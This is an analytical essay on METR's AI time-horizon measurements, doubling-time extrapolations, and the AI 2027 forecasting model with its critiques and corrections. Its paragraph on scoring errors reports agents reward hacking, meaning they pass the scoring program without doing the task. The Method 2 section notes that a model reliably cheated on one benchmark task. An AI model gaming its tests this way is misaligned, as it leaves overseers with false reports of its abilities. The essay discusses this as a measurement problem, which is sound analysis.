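METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

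It then gives a model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results. The AI's own working time doesn't count, so a two-hour task still counts as two hours if an agent finishes it in ten minutes.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. For a task of length *t*, the predicted chance of success is

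P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *β* sets how steeply success falls. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate *p* as h × (1/p − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>. The 50% horizon is therefore *h* itself, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>.

A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. On that curve, the model should complete 43% of eight-hour tasks but fail one in five half-hour tasks. Extended to 99% reliability, the curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because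 measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025 it found that this exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. The doubling time depends on where the line starts, and since January 2026, when METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, also on which tasks the models attempt:

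| Models released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The first row changes little, partly because METR kept the old scores for models released before 2023. The new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth between the two models look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. So some of the apparent speed-up is due to the choice of tasks, though both sets of tasks show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period.

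### From a trend to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the horizon at time *t* is

H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/d</sup>

where H<sub>0</sub> is the horizon at the starting date t<sub>0</sub> and *d* is the doubling time. Turned round, the wait until a required horizon *H* is *d* multiplied by log<sub>2</sub>(H/H<sub>0</sub>), the number of doublings still to go.

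In May 2026, METR published an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A work-year is roughly 2,000 hours, about 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach it. The table repeats the calculation for a work-month and for three work-years, counting from May 2026.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
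|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 17 months (October 2027) | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 27 months (August 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 32 months (January 2029) | 44 months (January 2030) | 76 months (September 2032) |

Only one of the nine dates falls in 2027, and it comes from pairing the fastest trend with the lowest requirement. To get a 2027 date from a higher requirement, a forecaster has to assume that the doubling time will shrink, as the AI 2027 team did. Raising the requirement from a month to three years delays the date by 15 months on the fastest trend and by three years on the slowest.

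There is no agreed way to choose that requirement. METR picked one month for two reasons, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes. An AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task could write large applications or make new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's background in the same way. The AI 2027 team asked forecasters. One of them expected an AI coder to need a horizon of about six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes about eight doublings, or more than two and a half years at four months per doubling.

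Forecasters also revise these guesses. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. If the doubling time stays at four months, the lower requirement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

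It isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole project alone. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a human, so it concludes that "there is no right answer". Its tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months require collaboration.

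The starting value matters less, at least when it is measured. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who has criticised these forecasts, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would bring the dates forward by only a month or two on the faster trends. Estimates for newer models are higher but indirect. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November 2026. If that is an 80% horizon, a work-year is about six doublings away and would be reached in spring 2028 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in November 2028 if each takes four months.

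### Errors in the measured horizons

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 are estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks it completes and tasks it fails, but the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, nearly four doublings wide. David Rein of METR emphasized that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

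The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each one as exactly known, even if it comes from very few attempts or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carries this uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts at which people failed raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some professionals fail. AI wrote practically all of the code for this reanalysis, but the pattern makes sense, since misjudging every task's human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

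An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short, recent models' horizons would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

Cheating also complicates the scores. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspect runs, and several people then decide whether to re-score them. At the top of the range, those decisions can change the estimated horizon a great deal. Suppose a model passes 60% of its 16-hour tasks if exploits count as successes and 45% if they don't. With a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, the first result gives a 50% horizon of about 31 hours and the second about 11.

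A more basic objection is that the tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also calls the group of people who supplied the times small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software work.

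METR grants much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. It found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Witkin's conclusion still seems too strong. Messy tasks may lower every model's score without stopping the growth in horizons, so they are a better reason to doubt the literal "12 hours" figure than to doubt that a trend exists.

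### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR addressed both the lack of long tasks and the tidiness of its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

METR still rates models on a large set of tasks by how long people take to complete them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

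Two of the new tests show how much weaker models are at work that a program cannot easily check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to judge or never be clear. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

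This weakness affects some of AI 2027's milestone dates more than others. A program can check much of a superhuman coder's work, but a superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, for example to design a useful evaluation. The length of checkable tasks that AI can complete could therefore reach a work-year on schedule while a superhuman AI researcher is still some way off.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

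In 2026, companies began to publish data on how their agents perform on real research work. OpenAI released monthly success rates by task length in September, Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

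Naam uses these data to argue that the charts behind short timelines are "badly misleading". By his reading, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the size of that adjustment doesn't much affect his overall conclusions. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

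He then compares the real figures with the 80% horizons that the ECI rule of thumb predicts. It predicts about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario is more than 100 times too high. The benchmark horizons in the first two comparisons are themselves extrapolated. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the agents OpenAI used in October were probably stronger than that model.

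Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each task. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. The benchmark's tidy tasks could plausibly explain the rest, given METR's own results on messy ones.

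Defenders of the trend can also reply that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap. Naam himself notes that even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings. A factor of 33 is about five, which would take about 15 months if each doubling took 89 days, 20 months if it took four months, and 35 months if it took seven. Even the shortest delay would push any date in 2027 to spring 2028 or later, unless the forecast already allows for the gap.

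Some forecasts already allow for the gap between METR's tests and real work. Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder would need extended as far as 1,200 years, because he thought AI might have to score that high on METR's tests to have the real horizon of a few months that he considers necessary. That is a far larger discount than Naam's. METR's one-month requirement also makes some allowance, because it includes the time a newcomer needs to learn the job. Adding Naam's factor to either requirement would count the same gap twice. But a forecaster who wants AI that completes a month of real work, as OpenAI's staff would time it, has to start from a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026. Reaching a month from there takes 9.3 doublings, which gives January 2029 on the fastest of the three trends, November 2029 on the middle one and March 2032 on the slowest.

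Another difference is that METR fixes its set of tasks before testing a model, while researchers at OpenAI decide each day what to give their agents. The choice matters because the agents' success rate varies by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team gave its agents equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, they would succeed 52% of the time. If the team came to trust them and shifted to 20% monitoring and 80% serving code, the success rate would drop to 36%, even though the agents were no worse. Such a shift could hide progress in OpenAI's figures. The figures could also overstate the agents' ability if researchers keep back tasks that they expect an agent to fail.

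Naam also claims that the gap is growing. This claim is more damaging, because extra doublings can't make up for a gap that widens as fast as the benchmark improves. He says OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. If the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are limited evidence, and the 80% figures are far shorter than the tasks in either group. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam is right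 about the 80% horizon but that the result doesn't carry over to the 50% horizon, because the agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Forecasts of automated coding use the 80% horizon, so he is testing the relevant figure, but bad requests distort that horizon most. If one request in ten is impossible whatever its length, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On October's curve, those impossible requests cut the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its true value, while the 50% horizon falls by less than 30%. If their share stayed constant, they would mostly lower the level of the measured horizon, which Naam's adjustment is meant to correct. But if their share rose over the summer as researchers tried bolder requests, it could have held the 80% horizon down while the agents improved. METR's 50% and 80% horizons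 have grown at very similar rates, so if the two horizons keep diverging in OpenAI's data, forecasters will have a strong reason to stop applying the benchmark's doubling time to real work.

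## The April 2025 timelines model behind AI 2027 and the case against it

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive in April 2025, before OpenAI and Google had published any of these figures. They had METR's first set of time horizons, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. They used two methods. In Method 1, they extrapolated the time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. In Method 2, they forecast when AI would master a research engineering benchmark, then added the time needed to get from the benchmark to real work at an AI company.

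Both methods are simulations that draw a value for each uncertain input from a probability distribution, calculate the resulting date, and repeat this thousands of times. The distribution of those dates is the forecast. Most of the inputs have lognormal distributions, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval. For example, an 80% interval from 1 month to 100 months has a median of 10 months.

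### Method 1: extending the time horizon

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none (fixed) |
| Horizon required, Lifland | 10 work-years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required, Jurkovic | 1.5 work-months | 16 to 4,000 hours |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
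| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones (subtracted) | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The two forecasters disagree most about the required horizon. Lifland set it at 10 years on METR's tests, which he equated with six months of real work because the tests are easier. Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outdo human coders long before its horizon reached several years.

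The doubling time is a compromise between several trends: 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant (exponential growth), 45% that it would shrink (superexponential) and 10% that it would lengthen (subexponential). Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. To see what that does, let the first doubling take *d* months and each later one a fraction *s* less. The doublings then take *d*, *d*(1 − *s*), *d*(1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup> and so on, which is a geometric series, and the first *n* of them take

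T(n) = d × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>) / s

As *n* grows, (1 − *s*)<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *d*/*s*. With *d* = 4 months and *s* = 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The 9.3 doublings from a 3.1-hour horizon to a work-year would take about 25 months, compared with 37 at a constant 4 months each. The April 2025 model had a median *d* of 4.5 months and a fixed *s* of 0.1, so its horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around January 2029, even if AI gives researchers no help.

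Here is how long the wait would be at the median values, before any allowance for AI's help:

| Growth | Jurkovic's requirement (10 doublings) | Lifland's requirement (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45 months | 73 months |
| Subexponential | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's required time horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast on the exponential curve, but only eight on the superexponential curve. The choice of required horizon therefore matters little to anyone who accepts the superexponential curve, even though the forecasters' answers ranged from 16 hours to 1,200 years.

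### Method 2: a benchmark and seven gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second method because it estimates the differences between tests and real work separately instead of combining them into a single required horizon. The method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a piece of model code run faster, each scored on a continuous scale. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the best. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and one because Claude reliably cheated on it.

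They counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. To estimate when this would happen, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then flattens towards a ceiling, to the record scores. With an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, the curve reached 1.5 some time in 2026. Their own forecasts differed from the curve. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ran from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

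An AI at that level would still lack several things that a superhuman coder needs. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to cross if AI progress continued at its 2024 rate:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
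| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The intervals around these medians are very wide. Lifland's interval for vague instructions runs from 0.8 to 45 months. He got it by guessing three ranges, having OpenAI's o3-mini combine them, and judging that the result "seems roughly right". The simulation treats the gaps as correlated, so when one gap is hard to cross in a run, others tend to be hard too. FutureSearch's forecasters were more pessimistic than Lifland about every gap except the first. For example, they thought an AI without ready-made tests would have to cope with dozens of colleagues whose goals are unclear and keep changing.

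### AI's help, and the resulting dates

Both methods first produce an amount of progress, measured in months at the 2024 rate. The simulation then shortens the wait, because better AI speeds up the research. In Lifland's median case for Method 1, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists (80% interval 2.5 to 40). Jurkovic's figure for the end point is 5.5 (2 to 20). If *f* is the share of the journey completed, the code sets Lifland's multiplier at

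v(f) = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)<sup>f</sup>

which is about 3.06 halfway. As in the scenario, overall progress runs at the average of *v* and 1. Sixty months of progress, roughly the median requirement in Method 1, then take about 31 calendar months. Method 2 also halves the growth in computing power from 2029 and slows human-driven progress from about 2028, because companies may not be able to keep raising investment and hiring.

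| Median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none given |
| Method 2 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

Each forecaster's all-things-considered date was later than these. Lifland, for example, expected the factors he had left out to cause more delay than acceleration.

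In May 2025, Lifland revised the model with changes that Peter Johnson, an outside reader, had suggested or inspired. They moved his median for Method 1 from August 2027 to February 2029, and for Method 2 from December 2028 to March 2030. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which added 13 months to the median in Method 1 and 8 in Method 2. In the new version, each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress. A field with ten years of effort behind it needs ten more at the same pace for the next step and twenty for the one after that, so faster research produces less progress than the first version assumed.

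### The dispute over the superexponential curve

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors and later that year published a detailed reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal argued that the published reasons for the superexponential curve barely supported faster-than-exponential growth, let alone a formula that reaches infinity within four years. One reason was that horizons had recently been doubling faster, but a one-off jump or a new, steady rate would explain that equally well. The team agreed that this was weak evidence.

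Another reason, given in a footnote, was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. titotal noticed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only 18 months apart. A chart of release dates therefore makes progress look faster than it was. The team withdrew the argument.

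They still defended the curve itself and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument starts from the fact that METR measures tasks by how long people need for them. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must go from 15 minutes to infinity in a finite time, which no exponential curve can do. They also argued that long tasks depend mostly on a few general skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has these skills for a 1,000-year project probably has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge.

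titotal was not convinced. At the model's median values, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. Nobody trains a much better model in five weeks at the normal pace of research, and AI's own contribution can't be the cause, because the simulation counts that separately.

The infinite-horizon argument is a good reason to expect that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but the forecast date depends on how early that happens. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reached several months, by which time they would already have met Jurkovic's median requirement. The team accepts that such a late change is conceivable but expects an earlier one.

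Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how much easier the longer doublings should be, without knowing what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave an *s* of about 0.07. Comparing weeks with years gave about 0.3. By these estimates, the formula bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He kept it because he found no better formula that was equally simple.

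The forecast depends heavily on *s*. Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 51 months if *s* is 0.05, 37 months if it is 0.1 and 28 months if it is 0.15. The April version allowed for no uncertainty in *s*, and Lifland corrected this in May.

titotal also complained that the starting horizon hardly affects the date, since it doesn't appear in the limit *d*/*s*. If AI could manage only 15-*nanosecond* tasks today, Lifland's requirement would be another 36 doublings away, yet the superexponential wait would grow only from 37 months to 45. On the exponential curve the same change would add more than 13 years.

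The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the doubling time above 4.5 months, because the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, and less capable AI should improve more slowly. With a starting horizon of one minute, the date moves by only three months if the first doubling still takes 4.5 months. If doublings instead take 4.5 months only once the horizon reaches 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 6.8 months and the date moves by 23 months.

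This answers the nanosecond example but doesn't make the forecast more reliable, because the date still depends mainly on *d* and *s*. The 80% interval for *d* alone puts the point at which horizons become infinite anywhere from 25 to 90 months after the start, and there was almost no data for estimating *s*.

### Running the model backwards

The model's formula for future growth also implies values for past years, and titotal checked these against what had happened. The values for AI's help to researchers were badly wrong. With Lifland's median values, the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed is below 1 before about January 2025, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. It is about 0.4 in April 2022, which implies that AI made algorithmic progress nearly three times as fast over the next three years. Jurkovic himself guessed that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 had made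 it 3% to 30% faster.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the *excess* over 1 to grow steadily, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives

v(f) = 1 + 0.1 × 75<sup>f</sup>

The corrected formula never gives a value below 1, and halfway it gives 1.87 instead of 3.06. Sixty months of progress then take 39 calendar months instead of 31. In the full simulation, the correction delayed the median by about nine months. The *Response* compares the corrected formula with six people's estimates of how much past models had helped, and the two roughly agree.

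The published superexponential curve also matched METR's earlier horizon measurements poorly. It matches them much better after the bug fix, which the team admits was partly luck, since they had never run this test before publishing. The exponential curve now fits worse. This is expected, because horizons doubled about every seven months for most of METR's record. Projecting a 4.5-month doubling time back four years makes the earliest horizon about 14 times too short.

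The team doesn't think such tests should count for much, because METR's trend has few data points and combines three different kinds of benchmarks. For the same reasons, the improved fit shouldn't count for much either. titotal made a similar point by drawing six curves through the same data, each with a plausible explanation. The curves put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The team agreed, and said the passage would have suited their own blog.

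The forecasters were less sympathetic to the complaint that the model had too many parts for so little data. They replied that if they had left out AI's help or diminishing returns, they would have had to adjust the final date for them by intuition, and nobody could have seen that adjustment.

The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, plus a few small ones of the team's own, moved Lifland's Method 1 median from August 2027 to November 2029. These corrections, none of which were based on news about AI, also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

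### The benchmark fit and the publicised graph

titotal's objection to Method 2 was that its benchmark curve rested on a guess. The records so far could not show where scores would level off, and a curve left to find its own ceiling put it close to the scores that AI had already reached. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved saturation by only about half a year, but every ceiling in that range lies above the 1.5 that they were waiting for. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never get there.

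The team defended its guess of 2.0 by noting that METR's estimates of the best achievable scores average 1.67. People had also already scored far above the low ceiling that titotal got by fitting the curve without a preset limit. This evidence rules out titotal's ceiling but hardly supports 2.0. A score of 1.5 is 75% of the way to 2.0 but 90% of the way to 1.67, and a logistic curve slows a lot between those points, so a ceiling of 1.67 would delay the forecast date for reaching 1.5.

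The simulation used the forecasters' own intervals for the saturation date, not the curve. titotal thought the write-up had suggested otherwise. The team pointed out that it had printed those intervals, but added a sentence to clarify that the simulation used them. They largely conceded the larger question of why RE-Bench was included at all. They had started Method 2 before METR published its time horizons and had run short of time, and they dropped the benchmark from their next model.

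Lifland also found a mistake in his estimate of the speed-and-cost gap. He had estimated how fast AI gets cheaper, when he should have estimated how fast a company gains useful labour. Thirty times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, are worth about 27,000 times as much labour if the speed factor is squared. Correcting the mistake makes the gap 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of his original 6.9 months.

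The most embarrassing problem was a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed horizons reaching the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. It looked like the model's output, but Lifland had drawn it with a simpler formula, in which each doubling gets 15% easier instead of 10%, to roughly approximate the effect of AI's help. He had meant to replace it with a run of the simulation but ran out of time. The team later found that this formula also had a bug, which put the curve at the very edge of the range the simulation produced for that date.

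By then Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly cited the graph, noting that OpenAI's newest models fell on its curve. The team apologised and published a corrected version. They also argued that the mistake had weakened their case, since the real simulation predicted shorter horizons for 2025 and the new models would have exceeded them. That argument is fair but limited because, as they acknowledge, the new models mostly showed that horizons were doubling quickly and gave little evidence of whether the doublings were speeding up.

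### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's wider complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of this model. In physics, a model earns that kind of trust by having a well-supported theory behind it or by matching data, and titotal thought this one did neither. With so many inputs that nobody can measure, a forecaster can easily end up with the date that he believed in at the start, and readers who see the code and the charts will take it for a finding. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

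The drop from 55% to 30% is the best evidence for this view. Someone who planned to leave a long course of study if a superhuman coder was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027 would have left in April 2025, partly because of a misplaced 1 in a formula.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid making this guess. A student deciding on law school pays now for a career that will last decades, and going ahead as usual amounts to assuming that AGI is far off. The advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't help until someone says what it means. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance that it arrives during a three-year degree would be 0.3%, and the student could ignore it. If the student gives even a little weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is many times higher. Since some number is needed, the team thinks "vibes+modeling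 is better than just vibes alone".

An explicit model also lets other people find its mistakes, which they can't do with an intuitive guess. Johnson and titotal could correct this one because its inputs and code were public. The team also cites an earlier model of AI takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key inputs moved the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. That correction also shows how far wrong a careful model can be while people are relying on it.

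Both arguments seem right, but they concern different uses of the model. It was worth publishing because it shows which assumptions a 2027 date depends on and how much the date changes without them. However, it was never precise enough to justify acting on the difference between a median of 2027 and one of 2029. In December 2025, the team added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful to readers when the model was published in April.

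## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Early forecasts such as the April 2025 model depend on AI helping researchers more and more. Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI sooner. In AI 2027's takeoff, nearly all of the speed has to come from AI labour, because training compute does not increase.

### Models before AI 2027

Earlier forecasters mostly tried to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report started from the compute needed to train something like a human brain. She accounted for better algorithms by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from those algorithms. Her median forecast for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

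Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 kept this method and added the feedback loop. He divided hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI takes over more tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. These three formulas calculate output from labour, capital and compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also links AI to the wider economy, where investment pays for chips and automation raises output, but building too fast is expensive.

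Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 and GATE gave 2034, using the inputs their makers chose. AI Futures Project follows both in modelling effective compute, but thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain for how much effective compute AGI requires.

### AI 2027's takeoff estimate

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a simpler method for the takeoff. They estimated how long the existing human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided that time by the pace multiplier, which rises as AI improves.

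The first stage runs from the superhuman coder, with a multiplier of 5, to the superhuman AI researcher, with a multiplier of 25. Suppose humans alone would need four years. At a constant multiplier of 5 the stage would take 9.6 months, and at a constant 25 it would take 1.9. If the multiplier instead grows by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the stage takes

T = 48 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 4.8 months

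which is close to the scenario's gap between March and August 2027. Applied to the scenario's later dates, the same formula implies that the three months to November contain about 16 years of human-only research, and the month after that about 50. If the multiplier stayed at 25 after August, those four months of progress would take more than two and a half years.

Nobody can observe how long humans would take to build a superintelligence without AI's help. For some of the later stages, the team used a diminishing-returns parameter that it had crudely estimated from its own guess about the first stage. Each doubling of the multiplier then took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. At that ratio, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.3 times the length of the first, so only physical limits would stop the acceleration.

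### Why faster coding speeds up research less

The multipliers were guesses too, and there are limits on how high they can go. Suppose coding is half of a team's work and AI makes it instant. A ten-week project now takes five weeks, and no further improvement in coding can shorten it. Output at most doubles. More generally, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work instant and humans do the rest, the speed-up is

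1 / (1 − f)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Automating 90% of the work gives a factor of 10, and automating 99% gives 100. The last few per cent matter most, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed.

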